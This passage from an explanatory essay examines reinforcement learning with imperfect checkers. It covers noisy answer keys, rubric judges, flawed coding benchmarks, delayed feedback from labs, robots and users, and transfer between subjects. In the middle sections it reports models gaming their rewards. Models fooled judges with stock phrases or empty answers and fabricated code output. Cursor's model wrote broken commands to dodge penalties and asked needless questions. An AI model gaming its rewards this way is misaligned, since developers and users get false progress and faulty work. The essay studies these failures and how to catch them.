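*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that such experiments use the wrong kind of noise. Real checkers are usually fixed programs that make the same mistake every time. If the answer key lists 12 when the right answer is 21, the checker will reject every correct attempt, and making 64 attempts instead of eight won't average the error away. In the paper's experiments, corrections like Cai and colleagues' brought no significant improvement when errors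 depended on the question. According to Gupta and Joshi, using the model's own wrong answers as the key lowered the score by 1.5 points when a tenth of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 when all of them were. The only remedy that worked was to check the keys again.

### Mistakes a model can learn to cause

Suppose a model solves 20 per cent of its tasks, and one attempt in a hundred contains a phrase that the judge always accepts. This fault would barely affect the results of a test before training. But attempts with the phrase pass every time, while the others pass one time in five, so each update makes the phrase more common. If each update multiplies the odds of the phrase by 1.5, it appears in 37 per cent of attempts after ten updates and 97 per cent after twenty. Random errors can't spread like this because the attempts that benefit from them share no feature that the model could learn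 to repeat.

A model can learn to exploit a real judge's mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to accept answers that opened the way reasoning typically does. By the end of training, 94 per cent of the model's answers were "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly because the model had learned to submit empty answers.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied how different faults in a checker affect training. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose right answers a program can compute, and deliberately added faults to the checker.

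False positives did more damage than false negatives, which mostly caused delay. When the checker rejected every correct answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved normally. But when a checker accepted any answer within a certain distance of the right one, nearly every attempt passed by about update 50. That left GRPO with almost no differences in reward to learn from, and the model stopped improving.

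Two other checkers accepted any answer that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy stalled at 64.3 per cent when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6 per cent when it was "python", compared with 85.6 per cent for a perfect checker. A model can write "Certainly!" and still do the sum properly, but to include "python", the model wrote code it could not run and made up the output. Training therefore reinforced a habit that produces wrong answers.

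Egashira and colleagues measure this by averaging the true advantage of all attempts that contain the word. If that average is negative and the word is common at the start, the model tends to collapse. If the word is rare, correct verdicts on other attempts usually make it disappear before the model learns to use it.

The checker's initial error rate did not reliably predict how good the trained model would be. When the researchers halved the range of accepted answers, keeping only those on one side of the right answer, the checker made fewer errors at the start but produced a worse model. One explanation is that the errors now all pushed the model in the same direction. A developer who picks the checker that scores best on a fixed set of answers could therefore end up with a worse model.

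### Over-optimisation

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton described a similar pattern for reward models in 2022. They used one reward model as a stand-in for the truth and optimised against another. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), optimising past a certain point lowered the score from the first model.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Only the noise averages out over many attempts. Early in training, the model can usually raise its score by doing better work. As those improvements get harder to find, exploiting the bias becomes the easier way to gain points. More training then makes the model worse even though its reward is still rising, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

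In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured reward hacking in medicine and science. They trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model against rubrics. To grade the answers, they used either GPT-OSS-120B or a weaker judge, GPT-4o mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used in their rubric experiments. Three leading models from different companies then graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but their grades were not used in training.

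Before training, the weak judge gave credit that the panel refused on 10.3 per cent of the medical criteria. To see what the model was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that its training judge had newly marked as met since the previous test. The table gives the share of this new credit that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
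| GPT-4o mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the apparent progress was false. The model's score on HealthBench peaked after 200 updates, and by update 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end. Versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in much the same way as the smaller model.

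*Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains why a stricter panel can't account for scores that move in opposite directions. The panel was itself made of language models and could have been stricter than the training judge, but a judge that always gives ten points less would still give higher scores when the work improved.

The false credit mostly came from ordinary careless marking. In about a third of cases, a criterion required two things and the judge accepted an answer with only one. In others, the judge gave credit for a claim that the answer only implied, or for being on the right subject without making the required point. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes, about a seventh as often.

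Accurate marking solved only part of the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the answers of the medical model trained with the strong judge on 85.8 per cent of questions, but without the rubric it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

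Over 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. It's much easier to list what a good answer should mention than to list every way it could be misleading or bloated. Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a likely but unproven cause, and they ran each configuration only once.

Retraining a judge helps until the model finds another fault. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers retrained judges on the tricks that had fooled them. This prevented all eight collapses the researchers had seen before, but a new search still found tricks that worked on the retrained judges between 9 and 31 per cent of the time.

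### Programmed tests make mistakes too

Test suites can also be wrong, even though they run the code. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported serious faults in a benchmark that expert engineers had already screened. The audit covered 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

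The auditors found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the problems they audited. In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one problem's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't mentioned in the task description, so a working fix with any other function name fails. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that weren't in the task description. The sample consisted of problems that a strong model often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. But even if the other 362 problems had no flaws, about 16 per cent of the benchmark would be flawed.

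OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark), while software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). The engineers were more likely to report tests weak enough to let an incomplete fix pass. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so they may contain more faults.

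These are benchmarks, but many training tasks come from the same kind of pull request. If a test requires a function name that the task description never mentions, every attempt will usually fail, and the developer pays for attempts the model learns nothing from. If the model uses the right name because it has memorized the original fix, training rewards it for memorization.

Tests can also pass code that a project wouldn't want. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by AI agents, most of which had passed the tests, without knowing who had written them. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of human patches that the projects had really merged, but even after an adjustment for this strictness, they would have merged only about half of the AI patches that passed. Some of the AI patches didn't fix the bug or broke other code, and others were badly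 written. A reward based only on these tests therefore leaves out part of what maintainers care about. The agents, which came from 2024 and 2025, might still have produced acceptable code if they had been able to respond to comments, as a human programmer would.

A weak test doesn't always lead to hacking. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which faulty tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points without harming results on new problems, and the number of false passes didn't grow over 800 updates. Training apparently produced no trick that worked across many tasks. But opportunities for hacking do exist. In a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks, an automated attacker found an incorrect patch that passed the tests for 28.5 per cent of them.

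### Where to spend a few expert checks

A developer who can't afford expert review of every attempt can still use experts to monitor a cheap checker. The simplest way is a spot audit, in which experts review a random sample of the attempts the checker accepted.

Audits are better at finding common tricks than new ones. If a trick appears in 10 per cent of accepted attempts, 29 reviews give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. At $86 each, they cost about $2,500. If the trick appears in 1 per cent, the developer needs about 300 reviews for the same chance, at a cost of almost $26,000. Audits have to continue throughout training, since a fault that is harmless in the first week may be in every attempt by the third.

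Experts can also supply some of the rewards. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker for one update in ten mostly fixed the stalled runs, but preventing a collapse required it for one update in two. In most cases the model kept using the trick but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. For 1,000 updates of 512 attempts, expert checks on every attempt would cost $44 million, so checking one update in ten would cost $4.4 million and checking one in two would cost $22 million.

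Another option is to send experts only the doubtful cases. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 suspicious tasks, which took 1,430 reviews instead of the 3,655 needed for the whole benchmark. OpenAI investigated further when the reviewers disagreed or weren't confident.

Which cases are checked can matter more than how many. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which training a model on its own most common answers eventually caused it to collapse. Supplying correct answers for 20 per cent of the problems prevented the collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they picked problems at random.

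A checker may be confident and wrong. In the VeriHarness experiments, all ten of Claude Opus 4.8's versions sometimes agreed on a wrong value. A model that has learned to fool a judge will also produce attempts that the judge doesn't doubt. Experts should therefore check some attempts at random, including ones that look safe.

The developer can also use a random sample of expert reviews to correct the cheap checker's average, a method called prediction-powered inference. Suppose a judge accepts 60 per cent of 10,000 attempts. Experts review 200 of the attempts, chosen at random, and reject 30 that the judge accepted and accept 6 that it rejected. The judge's pass rate is therefore too high by about (30 − 6)/200, or 12 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 48 per cent.

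The 95 per cent margin of error is about 5.7 points. The 200 expert verdicts alone would give a margin of 6.9 points, and reducing it to 5.7 would take about 93 more expert reviews, costing $8,000. A better judge saves more. If the judge disagrees with experts a third of the time, as OpenAI's automated grader did, this simple correction can be less precise than ignoring the judge. More elaborate versions avoid this by giving a poor judge less weight.

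A developer can use the corrected average to judge whether the model is really improving and when to stop. The correction doesn't fix the rewards, because taking 12 points off every attempt wouldn't change GRPO's updates. To fix them, the developer has to find out what the 30 wrongly accepted attempts have in common. If most of them are long reports with invented references, the next version of the checker needs to look up the references.

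## Results that arrive late: overlapped training, laboratories, robots and users

A developer can't hurry a laboratory test that takes a day, but the model can start on new attempts while the test runs. If *k* batches can be in progress at once, an update can happen about every

max(*u*, (*g* + *v*)/*k*)

where *g* is again the time needed to generate a batch, *v* the wait for its checks and *u* the time needed to change the weights. Suppose checks take a day, while generating a batch and changing the weights take only minutes. With four batches in progress, results arrive every six hours, and 1,000 updates take about 250 days instead of 1,000.

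Overlapping shortens the run but doesn't make the checks cheaper. If experts do the checking, the developer pays for the same number of hours but needs four times as many experts working each day.

### Learning from an older model's attempts

While one of the four batches is being checked, results from the other three arrive, and each set of results updates the model. The model therefore learns from attempts that are three updates old. This lag, called staleness, grows with the number of batches in progress. If each check took a day, a developer who wanted an update every ten minutes would need 144 batches in progress, and each would be 143 updates old when its results arrived.

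A verdict on a stale attempt concerns what an older model did, and the current model may make different mistakes. GRPO allows for small changes by multiplying each token's advantage by

ratio = token's probability now / its probability when the model wrote it

If a token's probability has risen from 20 to 30 per cent, the ratio of new to old is 1.5. GRPO clips this ratio to limit how far an update can move the token's probability. An exact correction for a whole attempt would multiply the ratios of all its tokens, but the product soon becomes extreme. If 1,000 tokens each have a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 21,000, and that one attempt would outweigh the rest of the batch. Developers therefore use approximations, which become less accurate as the model changes.

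They could also avoid staleness by merging the four batches into one large batch and updating once a day. In Li and colleagues' mathematics experiments, batches of up to 8,192 attempts wasted few checks. Overlapping is therefore most useful once batches are so large that enlarging them further brings little benefit.

### Where the lag comes from

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) divides staleness into the updates that happen while the model is still writing an attempt and those that happen while the finished attempt waits its turn. Chikhi, Zuin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the total for their system, ASP, as

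lag ≈ *Q* + (time to save, convert and load new weights + time to generate) / time per update

where *Q* is the number of batches already waiting when a new one arrives. ASP scores attempts as part of the update, so the formula has no separate term for checking. A slow outside check would add its own length divided by the time per update.

ASP keeps the lag small by sending out new weights after every update and pausing generation when too many batches are waiting. In one test, the queue was almost always empty and the lag was about 3.3 updates. A 30-billion-parameter model learned to solve mazes about as well as it did with a system that waits for each batch. The test lasted only 30 updates, too few to rule out harm that builds up slowly.

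With 64 chips, ASP took 215 seconds per update on average, compared with 927 for the system that alternates between generating and training. The two systems also differ in other ways, so overlapping doesn't account for the whole difference. For example, ASP predicts how long each answer will be and groups answers of similar length, so that short ones don't have to wait for long ones. This scheduling alone cut the time per update from 238 to 212 seconds.

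### How much staleness is too much?

In *DeepSeek-R1*, the last attempts trained on in each round were 15 updates old, so training can tolerate some staleness. But training with an ordinary version of GRPO can fail suddenly. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) describes repeated runs with different random seeds that had nearly identical curves and then collapsed at the same batch, so the collapse wasn't due to chance.

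Better algorithms allow training on older attempts. *GAC* (2026) introduces a method that adjusts the updates themselves. With attempts 16 updates old, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 53.7 per cent on seven reasoning benchmarks, compared with 53.8 per cent for training without staleness. Two other corrections scored four to five points lower. With attempts 32 updates old, ordinary GRPO collapsed, while training with GAC remained stable.

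Staleness is a particular problem when a few attempts run much longer than the rest. Many systems pause the unfinished attempts, update the model on the finished ones, and then have the updated model continue the paused attempts from where they stopped. A finished attempt may therefore contain text from several versions of the model. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a technical report on a scientific model, describes training with this method plus a correction for staleness.

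Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *RollVerify*, measured the damage such mixed attempts do and tried to repair them. For each token they calculate the shift, how far the ratio of new to old probability is from 1. A token whose probability rises from 20 to 21 per cent has a shift of 0.05. Before resuming an attempt, their software cuts it at the first segment with an average shift of at least 0.01, or at the first token whose probability has at least tripled. The current model continues from there.

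The table compares this method with others. Yao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for up to 500 updates. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| How training handles long attempts | Average score | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for all of them | 57.3 | 98.1 |
| Pauses and resumes them, with no further correction | 45.9 | 51.6 |
| Also discards attempts more than one update old | 49.6 | 64.5 |
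| Reweights them with VESPO | 51.5 | 52.0 |
| Reweights them with SAPO | 55.1 | 51.5 |
| Reweights them with GSPO | 55.2 | 51.8 |
| Cuts and repairs them with RollVerify | 57.2 | 57.5 |

Pausing attempts without repairing them nearly halved the computation but lost over 11 points. Repairing them recovered almost all of the loss and kept most of the saving. The saving grew with the length of the attempts, from about 9 per cent with a limit of 8,000 tokens to almost half with a limit of 64,000.

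The number of updates was a poor measure of how stale an attempt is. In a test with a smaller model, discarding attempts more than one update old left the AIME 2024 score at 21.2 per cent, while discarding those with an average shift above 0.005 raised it to 29.9, about the same as with no staleness. But this stricter limit discarded so many attempts that the run used more computing than waiting would have.

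These losses seem to contradict the maze experiment, where a lag of 3.3 updates did no visible harm. The mathematics runs were much longer, and their attempts mixed text from several models, whereas in ASP the same model generates an attempt from start to finish. Either difference could explain the apparent contradiction.

RollVerify's repairs don't help much with slow *checks*. An expert's verdict applies to the complete attempt, so replacing the ending would make the verdict useless. Reweighting still works on a graded attempt. In the table, the best reweighting method recovered about four-fifths of the lost points with almost no extra computing.

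### Producing attempts is the bottleneck in software training

Some delays can be avoided without staleness. In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) timed GRPO training of a 14-billion-parameter model on three kinds of task.

| Task | Producing attempts | Checking them | Changing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, checked by fixed rules | 72% | 5% | 23% |
| Programming, checked by running the code | 66% | 13% | 21% |
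| Tasks scored by a model judge | 71% | 7% | 22% |

Much of the time in the first column is spent waiting. The longest answer in a batch can be 25 to 32 times as long as a typical one, and processors that finish earlier sit idle until it is done.

RollPacker therefore starts more work than it needs. To get 128 problems with eight attempts each, it starts 160 problems with ten attempts each and keeps the first 128 problems to reach eight finished attempts. The remaining problems go into a queue. Once the queue holds 128, the system runs them together and waits for every attempt to finish.

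Once generation was faster, checking took up a larger share of training time, nearly 22 per cent, even though the checks were no slower than before. About 5 per cent of programming problems produced code that ran until the 30-second time limit, and the whole batch had to wait for it.

Gao and colleagues checked each attempt as soon as it finished, while the model was still writing others. They also shortened the time limit to 1.5 times the longest run of any correct solution so far, within a range of 2 to 30 seconds. If the slowest correct program took four seconds, the checker stops the next one after six seconds. For a 7-billion-parameter model, improvements to the checking stage raised the overall speed from 1.30 to 2.01 times that of the standard system. The complete system was 2.03 to 2.56 times as fast as the standard system, depending on the model.

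Both shortcuts could teach the model the wrong thing, because a correct but unusually slow program now fails and keeping the first eight of ten attempts favours short answers. But the accuracy curves stayed nearly identical to those of ordinary training, so any harm was small on these tasks.

Other projects also find that producing attempts takes the most time. In *Heddle* (2026), a coding agent's slowest attempt took over four times as long as the median, because a few attempts needed many more steps or slower tools. *Intern-S2-Preview* names generation as the main computing bottleneck. In the Dockerless experiments, the slowest of three checkers took only 7.2 per cent of the time per attempt, and Huang and colleagues' image judge could run in the background. The problem gets worse as tasks get longer. *QwenGyre* (2026) deals with agents that work for hours. One slow attempt can hold up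 its whole group, because GRPO needs all the group's rewards to calculate an average.

Adding enough hardware for generation can move the bottleneck. When Chikhi and colleagues expanded their system to 128 chips, updating the weights became the slowest part.

For software, a perfect instant checker would therefore save little time, shortening the programming run in the table by at most 13 per cent. But when GPT-5 does a professional task and an expert grades it, the grading takes up 96 per cent of the time.

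### When the attempt itself is slow

Some tasks include actions that take hours no matter how fast the model writes. A machine-learning engineering agent, for example, may write a short training program in seconds and then have to run it for a day to see whether it works.

Overlapped training can bias such an agent toward quick actions. Suppose it can train a small model in one minute or a better one in ten. In an hour, a machine can return 60 results from the quick option or six from the slow one. The software then makes ten times as many updates from quick actions, and the agent comes to prefer them before the better results have had much influence. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) observed this and corrected it by multiplying each update by the length of the action, so that sixty one-minute actions count as much as six ten-minute ones.

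In practice, time does have a cost. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, estimate how much reward the agent normally earns per unit of time, and charge each action for the time it takes:

value of an action = reward − (usual reward per hour × hours taken)

An agent that usually earns 0.3 points an hour would earn 0.1 points in 20 minutes, so a 20-minute action is worth taking only if it earns more than that. With a fixed time budget, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way earned 19.2 per cent more reward than with ordinary RL on MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, and 85.7 per cent more on NanoGPT, which involves training a small language model.

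The first method stops the agent from favouring quick actions merely because their results arrive sooner, while the second makes it choose quick actions when the time saved is worth more than the better result of a slower action.

### Learning during a long attempt

An agent can also learn from feedback during an attempt, without any change to its weights. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research team, measures this with 134 tasks in science, software, professional work and other fields. Agents get at least 12 hours for each task, and human experts needed an average of 57 hours.

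The agents can get feedback from their own tests and simulations as often as they like. They can also submit their work to a slower judge, which applies hidden tests or grading criteria and returns a score or comments. When grading takes a long time, they can keep working while they wait.

Averaged over all the tasks, scores closely follow the curve

*S*(*t*) = *S*max / (1 + (*t*mid/*t*)^β)

where *S*max is the highest score the agent approaches, *t*mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β controls how steep the curve is. With a ceiling of 60, a halfway time of one hour and β equal to 1, for example, the score is 30 after one hour, 40 after two, 48 after four and 55 after twelve. Each extra hour brings less than the one before. When the researchers fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours, it predicted the average score for the rest of the 12 hours to within about one point.

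The curve describes averages. On a single task, agents often make no progress for hours and then improve sharply. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the published analysis of the first detected gravitational wave. It submitted 224 versions in 12 hours, and only 27 noticeably improved its best score, which rose from 42.8 to 67.0. The judge scored each part of the analysis separately, which showed the agent which part was losing the most points. An hour of work on that part raised its score from 64.2 to 89.0.

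To test whether longer runs do better simply because the agent has more chances to get lucky, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 12 hours on each of 17 tasks, either as one continuous run or as six separate two-hour runs. The continuous run scored 43.0 on average, and the best of the six short runs scored 36.1, so keeping the agent's notes, files and earlier feedback added about seven points.

Newer models also gain more from the same feedback time. On 18 tasks where models started at a similar level, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) gained about eight times as many points in two hours as GPT-5-Codex (September 2025). A larger share of the later models' submissions set a new best score, though these models didn't consistently submit more versions.

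Everything an agent learns in this way is lost when the run ends, unless someone saves its notes or uses the run for training. Training on full 12-hour attempts would be slow, since 1,000 updates in a row would take 500 days. Opus 4.8 reached about three-quarters of its 12-hour score within two hours, so a developer could train on two-hour attempts and make six times as many updates in the same period. But the model would then get no practice at the later stages, where most changes fail and the agent has to protect what already works.

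### Laboratories and robots

Computing can't make cells or chemicals react faster. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to lower the cost of making a protein with the contents of broken-up bacteria instead of living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients, robots prepared them and measured how much protein each produced, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round.

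The experiments ran for six rounds over six months. The cost fell to $422 per gram of protein, 40 per cent below the $698 of the best published method, and the yield per litre was 27 per cent higher. GPT-5 used the results only to choose the next experiments, and its weights did not change, so another model would need the data to benefit from them.

The reactions took about 20 hours, but a round took a month on average because staff had to prepare and load ingredients, buy new ones that GPT-5 suggested, and fix equipment problems. In the first round, measurements of the same mixture often varied by over 40 per cent. Staff reduced the typical variation to 17 per cent by changing several ingredients so that machines could dispense them more accurately. They also tested each mixture four times, and averaging four independent measurements halves the random error.

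The laboratory made up for having few rounds by testing thousands of mixtures in each. Smith and colleagues count 29,527 mixtures in total, while OpenAI's announcement gives over 36,000. This approach suits a search for one good recipe but not ordinary RL, because 1,000 updates at one a month would take 83 years.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the saving was due to GPT-5. Between rounds, people improved the DNA and the bacterial extract, which together make up over 90 per cent of the cost of the earlier method. Before the fourth round they also gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing that method. One of the project's leaders told R&D World that people had chosen the problem. The experiment had no comparison run in which a person or a simpler search program planned the experiments with the same help.

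Robots have a similar limit, because a real arm can't practise faster than it can safely move. Suppose a robot takes two minutes to fold a shirt, and someone needs another minute to crumple it and put it back. A batch of 512 attempts would take one robot over 25 hours. Twenty robots could finish it in 77 minutes, but 1,000 updates, with one batch for each, would still take 53 days around the clock. The robots would also wear out, and a camera or a person would have to judge each shirt. Unlike in the protein project, training would change the weights after every batch, so the robots would keep the skill.

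### Users as checkers

The developer of a product with many users can collect feedback on its model's work at almost no cost. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its programming model on users' reactions. The training rewards the model when a user keeps its edit and penalises it when a user complains.

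Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns the users' reactions into rewards, updates all the model's weights, tests the new version and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. In a test comparing versions on real users, the new version's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent, and the model responded 10.3 per cent faster. Jackson and colleagues don't report how many cycles produced these gains, so the gain per cycle is unknown.

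Cursor could overlap more cycles, but it prefers to train on attempts by the current model or one very close to it. User reactions are so noisy that each update already needs a large batch, and using attempts from older models would add another source of error. With one update per cycle, 1,000 updates would take about seven months.

The model soon learned to exploit the rewards. Cursor at first threw out examples in which the model wrote a tool command incorrectly, so the model learned to write broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad reward. Later it began asking users unnecessary questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both problems by changing the rewards.

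Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to hide, because they want their work done and will complain if it isn't. That is true of faults that users notice, but an edit with a security hole may stay in a project for years because nobody has noticed the hole, and the model would get a good reward for that edit.

Reactions also arrive later as tasks get longer. Most users now respond within an hour of an edit. Cursor expects future agents to work in the background for hours at a time. Users will then react less often, but each reaction will cover a complete piece of work.

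### What simulation saves, and where it misleads

In a simulation, a robot can practise faster than real time, and a developer can run many copies without buying more robots. If the shirt-folding simulation ran 100 times faster than real time, the 53 days of practice would take about 13 hours. Software is even easier to simulate, because a copied computer behaves almost exactly like the original. Kourabi and Patel report that the systems used to train the Chinese model Kimi can run over 10,000 environments at once.

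A simulation is also a kind of checker, and its errors can mislead training in the same way. If a simulated floor has slightly too much grip, a robot may learn a gait that makes it slip on a real floor. Jackson and colleagues find people much harder to simulate than computers. A model playing a customer may always give clear requests, so an agent trained with it would get no practice with customers who don't.

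Federico Cassano, one of Composer's developers, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the training environments have to resemble a user's computer as closely as possible, because the model can sometimes detect a fake one. It could then learn behaviour that it uses only during training.

Small physical experiments can mislead in the same way. The protein project tested most mixtures in plates with 384 wells, then retested the best ones in larger tubes, where more oxygen reaches the mixture. Of the six best mixtures, the one that made protein most cheaply in tubes had the lowest yield in the plates. It produced 0.29 grams per litre there and 3.04 in tubes. The mixture with the highest yield in the plates was the second most expensive of the six in tubes, though its plate measurements varied widely. Choosing from the plate results alone could therefore have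 led to the wrong mixture.

Developers can combine simulated and real practice. Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated environments, where attempts are plentiful, and uses real users' reactions to correct what the simulations get wrong. A robot developer could do the same by running the first 950 of 1,000 updates in simulation and the last 50 on real robots. With 20 robots, those 50 updates would take less than three days. This would work only if the robots had already learned most of what they needed in simulation.

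## Whether skill from cheaply checked tasks carries over to costly ones

A model could learn professional work the way a robot learns from practising mostly in simulation, by training mostly on tasks that are cheap to check and only a little on real ones. Expert reviews of all 512,000 attempts in a training run would cost $44 million. If the model can learn 95 per cent of what it needs from tasks that a program checks, only 25,600 attempts need an expert, and the reviews cost $2.2 million. If nothing carries over, the developer has to pay the full price in every new field.

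### Reasons to expect a little or a lot

In an essay for Oxford AIGI, Ord predicts that RL will bring narrow gains, based mainly on DeepMind's work on Atari games. DeepMind hoped that an agent trained on one game would use what it had learned in others, but practice at one game usually made it harder to learn the next. The company ended up with a general method for training agents that each specialised in one game. Text prediction gave models broader abilities because the training text covered thousands of subjects that nobody had set out to teach. The developers of GPT-3 and GPT-4 discovered some of these abilities only when the public tried the models. In RL, by contrast, a model practises only the tasks that somebody has built.

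The Atari agents, however, started with no prior knowledge. A language model has already been trained on a lot of text about law and medicine, so it may mostly need better working habits, such as splitting up a problem or checking a result. Those habits are useful in any subject, and a model could learn them from mathematics.

Some people expect a similar carry-over from short tasks to long ones, though success on short tests predicts much less about an AI than about a person. Models can already pass many work trials for jobs they can't do. The argument for carry-over is that an AI that could reliably do a week of real work could perhaps do a year of it, one week at a time. Employers rely on similar reasoning when they hire someone for years after a week's trial.

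### From mathematics to medicine, law and conversation

Researchers can measure transfer directly by training a model on one subject and testing it on others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model only on math problems, checking its answers against an answer key. They trained another copy to imitate a larger model's correct solutions to the same problems. The table gives the percentage of questions each version answered correctly.

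| Test | Before training | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

RL on mathematics raised the science score by 15 points and the programming score by 11, but the medical score by less than three. The gains aren't always smaller on tasks less like mathematics, though. The score on CoQA, which asks conversational questions about a passage, rose from 10.0 to 28.2. The starting model had not been trained as an assistant, so some of its improvement may have come from learning to answer in the expected form.

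Imitation did almost as well as RL in mathematics but damaged several other skills. Huan and colleagues found that imitation changed the model's word choices much more than RL did, including on unrelated subjects. In mathematics, RL mostly changed how often the model used logical words such as "But" and "So". A developer who uses RL on easily checked tasks may therefore gain little in medicine but seems unlikely to lose much.

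*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 published models with their pre-RL versions. Models trained with RL on mathematics, programming or both improved by an average of 11.08 percentage points on mathematics tests and 5.82 on programming tests. On tests of medicine, law, finance and checking statements against tables, their scores fell by 0.27 points, which is close to no change.

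The published models had different training methods and data, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each. One copy was trained on mathematics, one on programming and one on knowledge-based subjects. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere, and the gap widened as training went on. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model given the same mathematics training gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere.

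These results support Ord's prediction, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. The copy that practised knowledge-based questions also got worse at knowledge-based tests, so the mathematics copy's poor results may have more to do with small models, or with those tests, than with transfer. Some of the scores are also suspiciously low. Before its finance training, one published model scored 3.26 per cent on PubMedQA, a medical test whose possible answers are yes, no and maybe. Guessing would score about 33 per cent, so the model probably lost most of its marks because its answers were in the wrong format.

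Making a model larger may not be enough to make its skills carry over. Where Hu and colleagues could compare several sizes of the same model, the larger ones gained more on the subject they had practised, without a matching gain in other subjects. But medical and legal exams depend heavily on facts, and practising algebra doesn't teach a model the side effects of a drug. A model might still carry over a habit of careful reasoning that would help with a real diagnosis but have little effect on its exam scores.

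In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether skill carries over to conversation, which has no answer key. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the prompts and the source of the reward. MATH-500 tests mathematics and HumanEval tests programming. The AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard figures show how often a model judge preferred the trained model's reply over a GPT-4 model's, and the AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for length.

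| Practice | Reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | answer key | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Conversation | reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics made the model much better at conversation, but it scored only about half as high on AlpacaEval as a model trained on conversation itself. More training on questions with answer keys wouldn't necessarily close the gap. Another group's model, trained on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, scored 30.3.

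Transfer in the other direction was almost complete. The copy trained on conversation, without an answer key, did about as well in mathematics and programming as the copy trained on mathematics. Just 1,000 conversation prompts produced well over half of the full gain on MATH-500, raising the score to 76.4. So few prompts are unlikely to have taught the model much mathematics. Training more likely brought out a skill that the model already had from pretraining, which would also explain why the choice of subject mattered so little.

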